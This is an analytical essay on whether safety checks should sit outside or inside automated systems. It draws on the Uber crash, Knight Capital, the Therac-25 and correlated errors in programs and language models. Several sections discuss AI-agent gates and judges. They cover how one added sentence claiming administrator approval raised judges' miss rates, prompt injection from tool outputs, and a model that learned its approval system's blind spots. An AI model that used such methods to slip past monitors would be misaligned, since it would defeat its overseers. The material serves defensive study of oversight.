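The Volvo system had its own radar and camera and could apply the brakes without correcting Uber's labels or using the planner's decisions. On this evidence, this outside check would probably have prevented the death or greatly reduced the force of the impact if Uber had left it on.

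### The operator and the camera

In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the human operator. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. The software's alert came 0.8 seconds after she looked up, too late for her to respond.

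The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards a stand-in pedestrian could see her from 637 feet (194 m) away.

The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But it also criticises Uber for relying on one person to watch for rare failures, which people do poorly. Until the autumn before the crash, Uber had put a second operator in each car to record unusual events, which also provided another chance to notice danger.

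Uber could also audit its operators using a camera that recorded the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A monitor that checked her attention could have raised an alarm then.

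### Uber's changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed controls both inside and outside the planner.

Inside the planner, the software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software could now also brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. Uber reported that these changes did not increase false alarms, but only for speeds up to 25 mph.

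Outside the planner, Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command braking. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. These changes suggest that the technical problems behind switching off Volvo's system were real but solvable.

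Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version would have recognised the pedestrian from 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. The version contained other changes, so the result does not show which repair mattered most. The result also came from Uber's own test of a crash its engineers had already studied.

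If both companies' simulations are right, a repaired planner would have responded more than two and a half seconds earlier than Volvo's system, allowing the car to slow gently instead of braking at the last moment. But Volvo's system would probably still have acted in time, and it was already in the car before anyone had discovered the planner's fault.

### Actions that can wait

A software agent can often stop and wait while a check runs, whereas a car keeps moving. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) usually places checks on agents where the surrounding software passes a request to a tool, so the request has no effect until the check approves it.

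Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company and needs human approval for any purchase above €5,000. If a manager takes three hours to approve a €6,000 order, the approval gate still meets the timing condition because the supplier has not yet received the order. The delay may be inconvenient, though, and Koch warns that people will bypass safety measures that make a system unusable.

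A check can stop an action only if it runs before the action is executed; after that, it can only reverse the action or stop the next one. ISACA describes an AI system that retrieves documents a user is not cleared to see. The information stays private if the system blocks the answer before showing it, but by the time a reviewer finds the problem, the user may already have read the answer.

Koch recommends enforcing a rule before execution when the relevant facts are available in time, the rule is clear, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would be too late. Checking a supplier against an approved list meets these conditions. Koch leaves the fairness of supplier rankings mainly to careful design, audits and human review.

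Holding an action for approval also has to be safe. A delayed purchase rarely hurts anyone, but an insulin pump that waits three hours for approval could. The gate therefore has a deadline for actions like this, as it does in a car.

### Harm that builds up

Some harms come from a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose Koch's purchasing agent splits a €30,100 purchase into seven orders of €4,300. Every order falls below the €5,000 limit, so a gate that checks each one separately approves them all. A gate that adds up the orders could require approval at the second one, when the total reaches €8,600. *Article 14 at runtime*, a contributed post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, gives a similar example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call can pass a check on its own, even though the sequence amounts to stealing the data.

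In such cases the gate needs to keep a record of what the agent has read, as well as check each action before it runs. It can then hold the export, which is the last step before the data leave the system.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in a case of this kind. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the events of 1 August 2012. Knight's order router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers, which still contained an old function. That function had once used a counter to stop sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter years earlier and never retested the function.

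When the market opened, the server sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Most of these trades would have looked ordinary individually. Knight limited the price of each order, but it had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of the order system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

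Knight also had a monitor that displayed its positions after each trade. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened, but the monitor could not stop new orders. Staff had to watch it, and it did not display the account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

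Even a check after each trade could have prevented most of the loss if Knight had linked it to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. That is an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. If $r$ is the rate at which a position grows and $D$ is the delay before an automatic cut-off takes effect, the position exceeds its limit by:

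$$\text{overshoot} = r \times D$$

The overshoot would have been about $2.5 million with a one-second delay and about $148 million with a one-minute delay. If Knight had lost money on that $148 million at the same rate as on the full position, it would have lost roughly $10 million. These figures are rough because the positions may not have grown steadily, but they show that a check that comes too late to stop any individual trade can still save the company.

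Knight had an even earlier chance. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Which premise survives

The Tempe crash and the Knight Capital trading failure both support the first premise. In Tempe, Uber's software made the wrong prediction, and at Knight, the router ran code that should have been removed.

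The third premise is true of only some checks. Knight's position monitor could not stop an order at any point, and Uber's alert gave its operator only 0.2 seconds. But Volvo's brakes could probably have acted in time, and a check on a purchase order can hold the order for hours. Since the premise is only that an outside check "may" be too late, it is a reason to measure the delay, but it does not show that the control has to be part of the process that forms the decision.

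Mavračić's warning about central platforms is still useful for machines that cannot wait. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres during a network delay of 0.2 seconds, and it cannot pause if the connection fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore requires critical protection to remain available locally when remote services are unavailable. This is a reason to put the check on the car and give it its own access to the brakes, as Volvo had done.

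## What an outside check can see and enforce

Even a check that can apply the brakes itself, and in time, will fail unless it has a rule it can enforce by intervening and enough information to recognise a breach. The second premise of the argument against outside checks is that a check outside the decision process has only the output or the record to go on. But an outside check could not enforce some rules even if it had every fact about the past, so this section discusses enforcement before information.

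### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

The simplest monitor follows a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

A monitor has no information about a program's future steps. Suppose a program has broken a rule but could still correct the breach with a later step. If the monitor waits, the program may never take that step. If the monitor halts the program, it will also stop programs that were about to comply. It can avoid both errors only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every breach shows after a finite number of steps and no later step can correct it.

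In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, then halts the program at its first attempt to send. In another example, once a customer has paid an online seller, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer. It cannot guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller may stop working, and halting the seller would not help.

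Halting a program cannot enforce a deadline such as "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because the clock keeps running. The deadline is still a safety property, since a breach happens at a definite moment. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps. Similarly, stopping an insulin pump cannot ensure that a patient never goes six hours without insulin.

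Schneider also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with it. A large program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the rule covers only those its writers identified. An AI agent that cannot send email might put the same text in a web request.

Halting monitors are easy to combine, because two of them running together enforce both rules. Goodloe's warning about conflicting responses applies to monitors that respond with a manoeuvre, such as a pull-up, because one monitor's manoeuvre can break another's rule.

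### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can work as follows:

1. The program attempts an action, and the monitor withholds it but lets the program continue as if the action had happened.
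2. The monitor keeps withholding actions for as long as the sequence breaks the rule.
3. When the sequence satisfies the rule, the monitor releases all the actions in order.
4. If that never happens, none of the withheld actions takes effect.

Databases use the same idea when they save a group of changes together or not at all.

Suppose any program that takes an action must eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce this rule, because a program that has not yet written a record may still do so. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding the program's actions until the record appears.

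With this method, the monitor can release a program's actions only when everything the program has done so far satisfies the rule. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. It eventually closes every file, but after its first step it always has at least one open. The monitor can therefore never release the actions, even though the program is complying with the rule.

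The method also fails for actions that depend on the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot simulate sending a message and use the reply to decide whether to send it for real, because no reply will come until the message is sent.

### A payment and a daily cap

AI agents often take actions of this kind, such as sending email, moving money and calling other companies' software. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, extends the theory to gates on these actions. Its main example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. The assistant must not email personal information to anyone not on an approved list, pay any recipient more than a set amount in one day, or send anything after the user withdraws its access.

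Ray wants the gate to prevent every breach without altering any action of a compliant agent. The main theorem gives the conditions for this. The rule must be a safety property that allows some behaviour, and the gate's memory must be able to track whether the actions so far comply. The theorem assumes the gate has the correct answer to every factual question the rule depends on.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. Suppose the agent proposes an irreversible payment. If the gate allows it and the confirmation never comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate can't undo the payment. If the gate blocks it, the gate has interfered with an agent that might have gone on to confirm the payment. Ray proves that no gate can avoid this problem, even one that can replace one action with another. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived,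 but that would not help if the confirmation were a supplier's receipt, which comes only after payment.

Adding a deadline does not let a gate enforce confirmation. "Every payment is confirmed within an hour" is a safety property, but the gate cannot produce a confirmation or stop time from passing, so it can only report the breach when the hour is up. Designers can instead require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce with one bit of memory per payment. They can also delay the commit point by having the bank hold payments long enough for the operator to cancel any that nobody has confirmed.

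A gate can enforce the daily cap exactly. It keeps one running total for each recipient and day, and it allows a payment of $v$ only if

$$s + v \le c$$

where $s$ is the total so far and $c$ is the cap. With a cap of €1,000, the gate allows payments of €600 and €300 to the same supplier, which bring the total to €900. It then blocks a payment of €200 but would still allow one of €100. Payments to other suppliers have their own totals, and the next day each total starts again from zero. A cap of this kind would limit the damage from the split orders in Koch's purchasing example, though not if the agent spread them over several suppliers.

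The guarantee depends on the gate receiving accurate facts. Ray requires a trusted clock to attach the date, because an agent that could choose the date could start a new total at any time. The gate must also identify recipients correctly. If it treats one person's two accounts as separate recipients, that person can receive twice the cap.

Designers also need to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies gives false comfort. Ray shows that software cannot always determine this if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Rules in such a language can imitate any computer program, so determining whether a rule will ever block an action is as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Caps, quotas and rate limits need only counters that go up, each compared with a fixed number, so software can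 always find the answer for them, although it may take a long time.

The ban on emailing personal information is also a safety property. It is hard to enforce because the gate has to determine whether a message contains personal information, and it may be wrong.

### A stall and a dose

Some hazards are easy to measure without relying on the system being monitored. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. A vane on the fuselage can measure that angle whether a pilot or a neural network is flying. If the wing stalls at 15 degrees, and the angle is now 9 degrees and rising by 3 degrees per second, the aircraft will stall in two seconds. A monitor can push the nose down before then without any information about why the controller raised it.

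The University of York's hierarchy of risk controls ranks assured external controls first, with the caveat that they don't suit every hazard. Its example is the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and too much or too little of either can hurt the patient. A learned system can recommend doses, but there is no equivalent of the stall margin. A bad dose shows in the patient's condition only after it has done harm, so the control has to be in the model that recommends the dose.

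Researchers at Imperial College London have tried this approach in a project linked to York. They tested clinical AI systems on expert-defined safety scenarios before deployment and compared the results with clinicians' decisions. For systems that learn by maximising a reward, they adjusted the reward to improve performance within preset safety constraints. Adjusting the reward is an internal control because it changes which doses the model learns to recommend.

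York's conclusion is too strong for some doses. If experts can describe a dangerous scenario precisely enough to test a model against it, programmers can often code the same description into a gate. For example, a gate could block any change that doubles a drug's dose in one step or raises it above a maximum. But such limits cannot detect an ordinary-looking dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

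The model cannot observe the future either, but it has learned from the records of many past patients which doses tend to come before harm. A separate monitor could learn from the same records, but it would then be another large medical model, as hard to verify as the one it monitored.

### Facts that only the check has

An outside check can also have better information than the system it checks. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for agents that manage cloud computers. The agent's model works with a disguised version of the system's state, without details such as exact network addresses. It submits each proposed action with a justification, and the gate compares the proposal with the true state and the operator's rules.

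Suppose an agent mistakes a critical database server for a spare machine and asks to shut it down. The request is valid, and the agent's reasoning may be sensible given what it was told. A check on the text alone could easily approve the request, but a gate that looks up what the machine does can refuse it.

He and Yu report that, in tests of their own prototype, rules applied to the true state blocked 93% of unsafe proposals. Comparing each proposal with its justification caught the other 7%, and the median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. Independent tests might give worse results. The guarantee also assumes that the gate has complete context and that every change to the system goes through it. If the operator's records still list the database machine as a spare, the gate will approve the shutdown.

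The second premise is therefore false for this kind of check, which has both the output and a separate source of facts. The warehouse gate had a similar advantage because it used the scanner's readings directly.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

For rules that depend on meaning, such as the ban on emailing personal information, designers often use a judge, a model that reads each proposed action and gives it a risk score. The gate blocks actions whose scores reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. How good this trade-off can be depends on how well the score separates violations from permitted actions.

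Suppose a judge gives only three scores, which unsafe and safe actions receive in these proportions:

| Score | Share of unsafe actions | Share of safe actions | Ratio of unsafe share to safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

If the gate blocks only actions with high scores, it misses 40% of unsafe actions and stops 5% of safe ones. If it also blocks all actions with medium scores, it misses 10% of unsafe actions and stops 30% of safe ones. If it instead blocks medium-scoring actions at random, half the time, it misses 25% of unsafe actions and stops 17.5% of safe ones.

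No other rule that uses only this score can do better. Blocking actions with medium scores adds about 0.8 percentage points to the false-alarm rate for each point it takes off the miss rate. Blocking actions with low scores adds 7. The best rule therefore blocks actions with high scores first, then medium, then low. Some unsafe actions receive low scores, so the rule has to block everything to miss none of them.

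Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the fewest false alarms for any target miss rate blocks the actions with the highest ratio of unsafe share to safe share. Ray applies the lemma to agents and concludes that no other rule, combination of judges or added software can produce fewer false alarms at the same miss rate if it works from the same information.

More information can improve the trade-off between missing unsafe actions and stopping safe ones. Suppose the gate can also check whether the recipient is on an approved list. Of the 30% of unsafe actions with medium scores, 27 percentage points go to unapproved recipients and 3 to approved ones. For the 25% of safe actions with medium scores, the split is 5 and 20. The gate can now block all actions with high scores, plus those with medium scores and unapproved recipients. It then misses 13% of unsafe actions and stops 10% of safe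 ones. Using the score alone, it would have to stop 27.5% of safe actions to achieve the same miss rate.

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% can be hard to tolerate. If 10 actions in 10,000 are unsafe, this gate catches about nine of them but also stops about 1,000 safe actions, so more than 99% of its interventions are mistakes.

Misses also add up over a long task. If each unsafe action has an independent chance $\beta$ of getting through, and the agent attempts $H$ of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

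$$1 - (1-\beta)^H$$

If a gate misses 5% of unsafe actions and its misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 unsafe attempts in a task gets through. To keep that chance below 5%, the gate could miss only about one unsafe action in 400.

These calculations assume that the gate doesn't change what the agent tries next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically as long as the gate allows everything. After a block, one stops trying anything harmful, while the other may propose a new violation. Tests on recorded actions would give the same result for both, but the second needs more interventions to stay safe. In Ray's reruns with a live gate, blocking actions did sometimes lead to attacks that did not happen without the gate.

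### Who authorised the action

Sometimes nothing in an action shows that it is unsafe. An agent's transfer of €500 to a new account is legitimate if the user asked for it, but may be theft if the instruction came from a web page the agent was reading. A gate that receives only the amount and account number cannot distinguish the two cases, however capable its judge is.

Ray tested whether judges use this information when they have it. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines users' requests with hidden instructions from attackers. Ray took the most important action from each of 123 tasks and made two versions with the same action, details and instruction wording. The instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source, such as the output of a tool, in the other.

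Ray then measured how often a judge gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score, counting each tie as half. A judge that ignores the source would get 0.500 on this measure.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Unauthorised version scored higher | Tied | Authorised version scored higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

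All three judges had the information they needed, but only the largest used it reliably. More context therefore helps a monitor only if the monitor can use it. In theory, extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, because that rule need not use it, but a particular judge may still do worse if it handles the extra text poorly.

The test covered only three small models, so it does not show how larger ones would perform. Ray created the unauthorised versions by changing the source of each instruction, which isolates the effect of the source but leaves out the ambiguity of real cases, such as a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email. The result also measures only which version scored higher, so a judge could give one version 21 and the other 20, count as correct, and still let both through a gate that blocks at 50.

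### A 5% target that blocked everything

A developer who wants to miss no more than 5% of unsafe actions can score a set of known unsafe examples and set the threshold so that no more than 5% of them fall below it. Conformal calibration adjusts this threshold to account for the limited number of examples. It guarantees the 5% target on average, provided that future unsafe actions resemble the examples.

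Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo. The items were 97 ordinary user requests, which counted as safe, and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as unsafe. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the results on the other.

At the 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything because there were too few unsafe examples, and even an excellent judge would have had the same result. Each threshold was based on half of the 35 unsafe items, which is only 17 or 18. Suppose a developer has 17 unsafe examples and a new unsafe action comes from the same source. Each of the 18 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new action has a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of scoring below all the known examples. Even the most cautious threshold based on those examples therefore allows for more than 5% misses, and the method falls back on blocking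 everything.

For a target miss rate of $\delta$, the developer needs at least

$$n = \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

unsafe examples. A 5% target takes 19, and a 1% target takes 99. A developer who wants a 5% risk over 20 steps can divide the target by 20 to get 0.25% per step, which takes 399. These are the smallest numbers that allow the gate to let anything through. A useful threshold may take many more.

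At a 10% target, most judges' thresholds no longer blocked everything, but they could still be very strict. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the gate missed 1% of unsafe items and blocked 78% of safe ones. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of unsafe items, but with so few examples the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%. Across all 23 judges and four targets, 26 of the 92 results met the target with statistical confidence. Another 42 seemed to meet it but were too uncertain to confirm, and 24 blocked everything.

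The judges also received only the text of each request or goal, without the agent's earlier actions or the source of the instruction. Some attackers' goals look harmless without that context. On a smaller set of 60 hand-labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters and a 10% target missed 6.4% of unsafe calls and blocked only 3% of safe ones. The two sets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing context reduced the judges' accuracy.

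A product described as a safety classifier may not be good at detecting a new kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, caught 85% of the unsafe calls in the hand-labelled set, with 9% false alarms. On the AgentDojo items, it caught 54%, with about the same share of false alarms. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, but many of the attackers' goals were ordinary actions that the user had not authorised.

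### Misleading the judge

An attacker may be able to change what the judge reads without changing the action. Ray added a short sentence claiming prior administrator approval to each of the 35 unsafe items. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. The results for the other three were inconclusive. Two of those, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed slightly fewer unsafe items with the added sentence.

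This was one fixed sentence, so a determined attacker might do better. The calibration guarantee would not protect the gate, because it assumes that future unsafe actions resemble the examples. A claim of prior approval has no effect on the daily cap, which only adds up amounts and compares the total with a limit. This is a good reason to write rules as counts or lists wherever possible and use a judge only for the rest.

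### Sequences of actions

A monitor that checks each action separately may miss a harmful plan whose steps all look innocent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model the company had trained for long tasks and used internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one example, each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI adds that a model that works effectively for a long time can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

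OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests, worked on the model's behaviour over long tasks, and gave users more visibility and control. It also added monitoring of the trajectory, the whole series of actions in a task, before restoring limited access. The response therefore combined internal and external controls. Although this is OpenAI's account of its own system, it is credible evidence of a weakness because the company had relied on the controls that failed.

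A sequence of steps can provide stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a single step. Suppose one task in 10,000 is leading to data theft, and each of ten steps is twice as likely in such a task as in an honest one. After one step, the chance of theft is still only about 2 in 10,000, too low to justify stopping the agent. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, all ten together multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the chance rises to about 9%. Real steps are seldom independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

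A sequence monitor that needs ten steps to detect a problem has already allowed nine, and some of those may have passed their commit points. Sequence monitoring therefore works best when the harm comes at the end, as when an agent exports stolen data. If designers know the dangerous sequence in advance, they can instead use a fixed rule, such as Schneider's ban on sending after reading, which stops the first attempt without estimating intent.

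### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for evidence of a purpose that the action alone may not show. For example, a request to list the files in a directory looks routine unless the model has just written that it is looking for passwords.

Reasoning can also give an earlier warning. If a model writes a plan before taking the first step, the monitor may be able to check the whole planned sequence without waiting for the steps to accumulate. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion early depends on access to this kind of text.

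However, written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to how models choose their actions. A monitor can stop an agent whose reasoning contains an explicit plan to break a rule, but the absence of such a plan does not prove that an action is safe, so checks on the action itself are still needed.

### Internal activations

Developers can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from examples that people have labelled. A developer might record a model's activations while it gives honest answers and while it gives deliberately false ones, then train the probe to tell them apart. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

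$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights. The gate blocks the action or sends it for review when the score is above a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so scoring adds very little computation, and the score is ready before the action takes effect.

A probe does not need the model to write down its intentions, but it still faces the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and it needs enough labelled examples to set the threshold. Developers usually have to stage these examples. A probe trained on models instructed to lie may respond to the instruction and miss a lie that arises in some other way. Developers also need to test the probe again after retraining the model, since the same activations may no longer represent the same thing. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations,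 so a customer who uses it over the internet depends on the developer to provide the probe.

The second premise doesn't hold for these monitors. A probe can be separate code that has no part in choosing the action and still have access to the computation that produces the choice. This access gives it more information but makes it less independent, because its only input is the model's own activations. If nothing in them represents the danger, the probe can't detect it.

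## Whether the system and its check fail together

A probe shares the blind spots of the model it reads. Other checks have the same problem if they share a sensor, some code or a mistaken assumption with the system they guard. A second control helps when the first one fails, so its miss rate in those cases matters more than its average miss rate.

### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose a planner fails to avoid 1 hazard in 100, and a gate also misses 1 in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both fail on 1 hazard in 10,000.

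Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each control's failures that come from a cause that defeats both. If each control fails with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is approximately:

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent failures.

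| Failures with a shared cause | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 100 | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of one control's failures have a cause that also makes the second control fail, adding the second control cuts failures by at most a factor of ten, however reliable the two controls are. Making both controls ten times more reliable then improves the pair only about tenfold, rather than a hundredfold as it would if they failed independently.

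The earlier estimate of one accident in 10 million hours for a monitored controller is just as sensitive to shared causes. That estimate assumed the controller issued a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours. If only 1% of those commands had a cause that also stopped the monitor from detecting them, the rate would rise to about one accident in 100,000 hours. Engineers seldom know this percentage in advance, because shared failures are rare and may not appear in tests.

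### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, which treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. Only eleven of the machines were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which led to deaths and serious injuries.

The older Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks that blocked an action unless the machine was in a safe state. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the software and did not duplicate all the hardware protection.

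Two of the overdoses happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Each treatment mode needed its own beam settings and equipment in the beam's path. If an operator entered one mode and then changed it within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, one part of the program moved the equipment to match the new mode, but another part kept the old beam settings. The software appears to have had no check that the equipment matched the beam settings.

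When AECL's engineers reproduced the fault, they measured a dose of 25,000 rads. For comparison, a patient injured at another hospital the following year was supposed to receive 86 rads in total. The fault that caused the overdose also kept the machine from detecting it, because the concentrated beam overloaded the chambers that measured the dose and made them indicate a low one.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same software error in a Therac-20 used for teaching. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students arrived, then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that some of these edits triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

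### How far the two machines can be compared

This is close to a natural experiment, because both machines had the same error but only one had independent hardware to stop it. The blown fuses are direct evidence that this hardware worked, so the case for independent protection against this one error is very strong.

The comparison is weaker for the accidents as a whole. The machines had different accelerators and somewhat different software, and nobody counted how often the error occurred on each. Leveson and Turner could not establish which software errors, if any, caused three of the six overdoses, and the Therac-20's hardware might not have prevented those three.

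The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when the same program operates a machine and carries out most of its safety checks. But they are only a partial test of internal against external controls. AECL replaced external protection with software that it had tested and documented poorly, so the accidents do not show how well a carefully built internal control would have performed.

The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different software error. The program checked the position of the equipment in the beam only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed a button at exactly that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

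An AECL manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented this one. They included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. This is the manufacturer's own claim, but it is plausible because such a circuit responds to the radiation even if nobody has found the error that causes it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

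AECL could have tried to restore independence by adding a second program written by different programmers. In this approach, called N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on another million tests and compared the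 results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 130. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

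About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and some came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. In the early analysis, all the shared faults affected programs from both universities, so recruiting from two places had not prevented them.

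Supporters of N-version programming argued that several versions could still be better than one, and the published counts partly support them. The average program failed on 702 tests in a million. If three programs were chosen at random, at least two would fail on about 37 tests in a million. Voting would therefore have cut failures about 19-fold, compared with more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. Any one of the six programs that never failed would have done better than the vote on these tests, but nobody could have identified them in advance.

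Knight and Leveson warned that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, though they did not conclude that it never works. They advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Almost two decades later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the question of correlated faults as debatable.

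Some systems compare the outputs of two programs to detect errors instead of voting. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway equipment that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This protects against an error in either program, but if both make the same error, the check doesn't turn the signals red.

Cost was long the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But the versions will not be very independent if the models make the same mistakes.

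### Errors that language models share

The system and its check often fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

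*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting could not identify which one.

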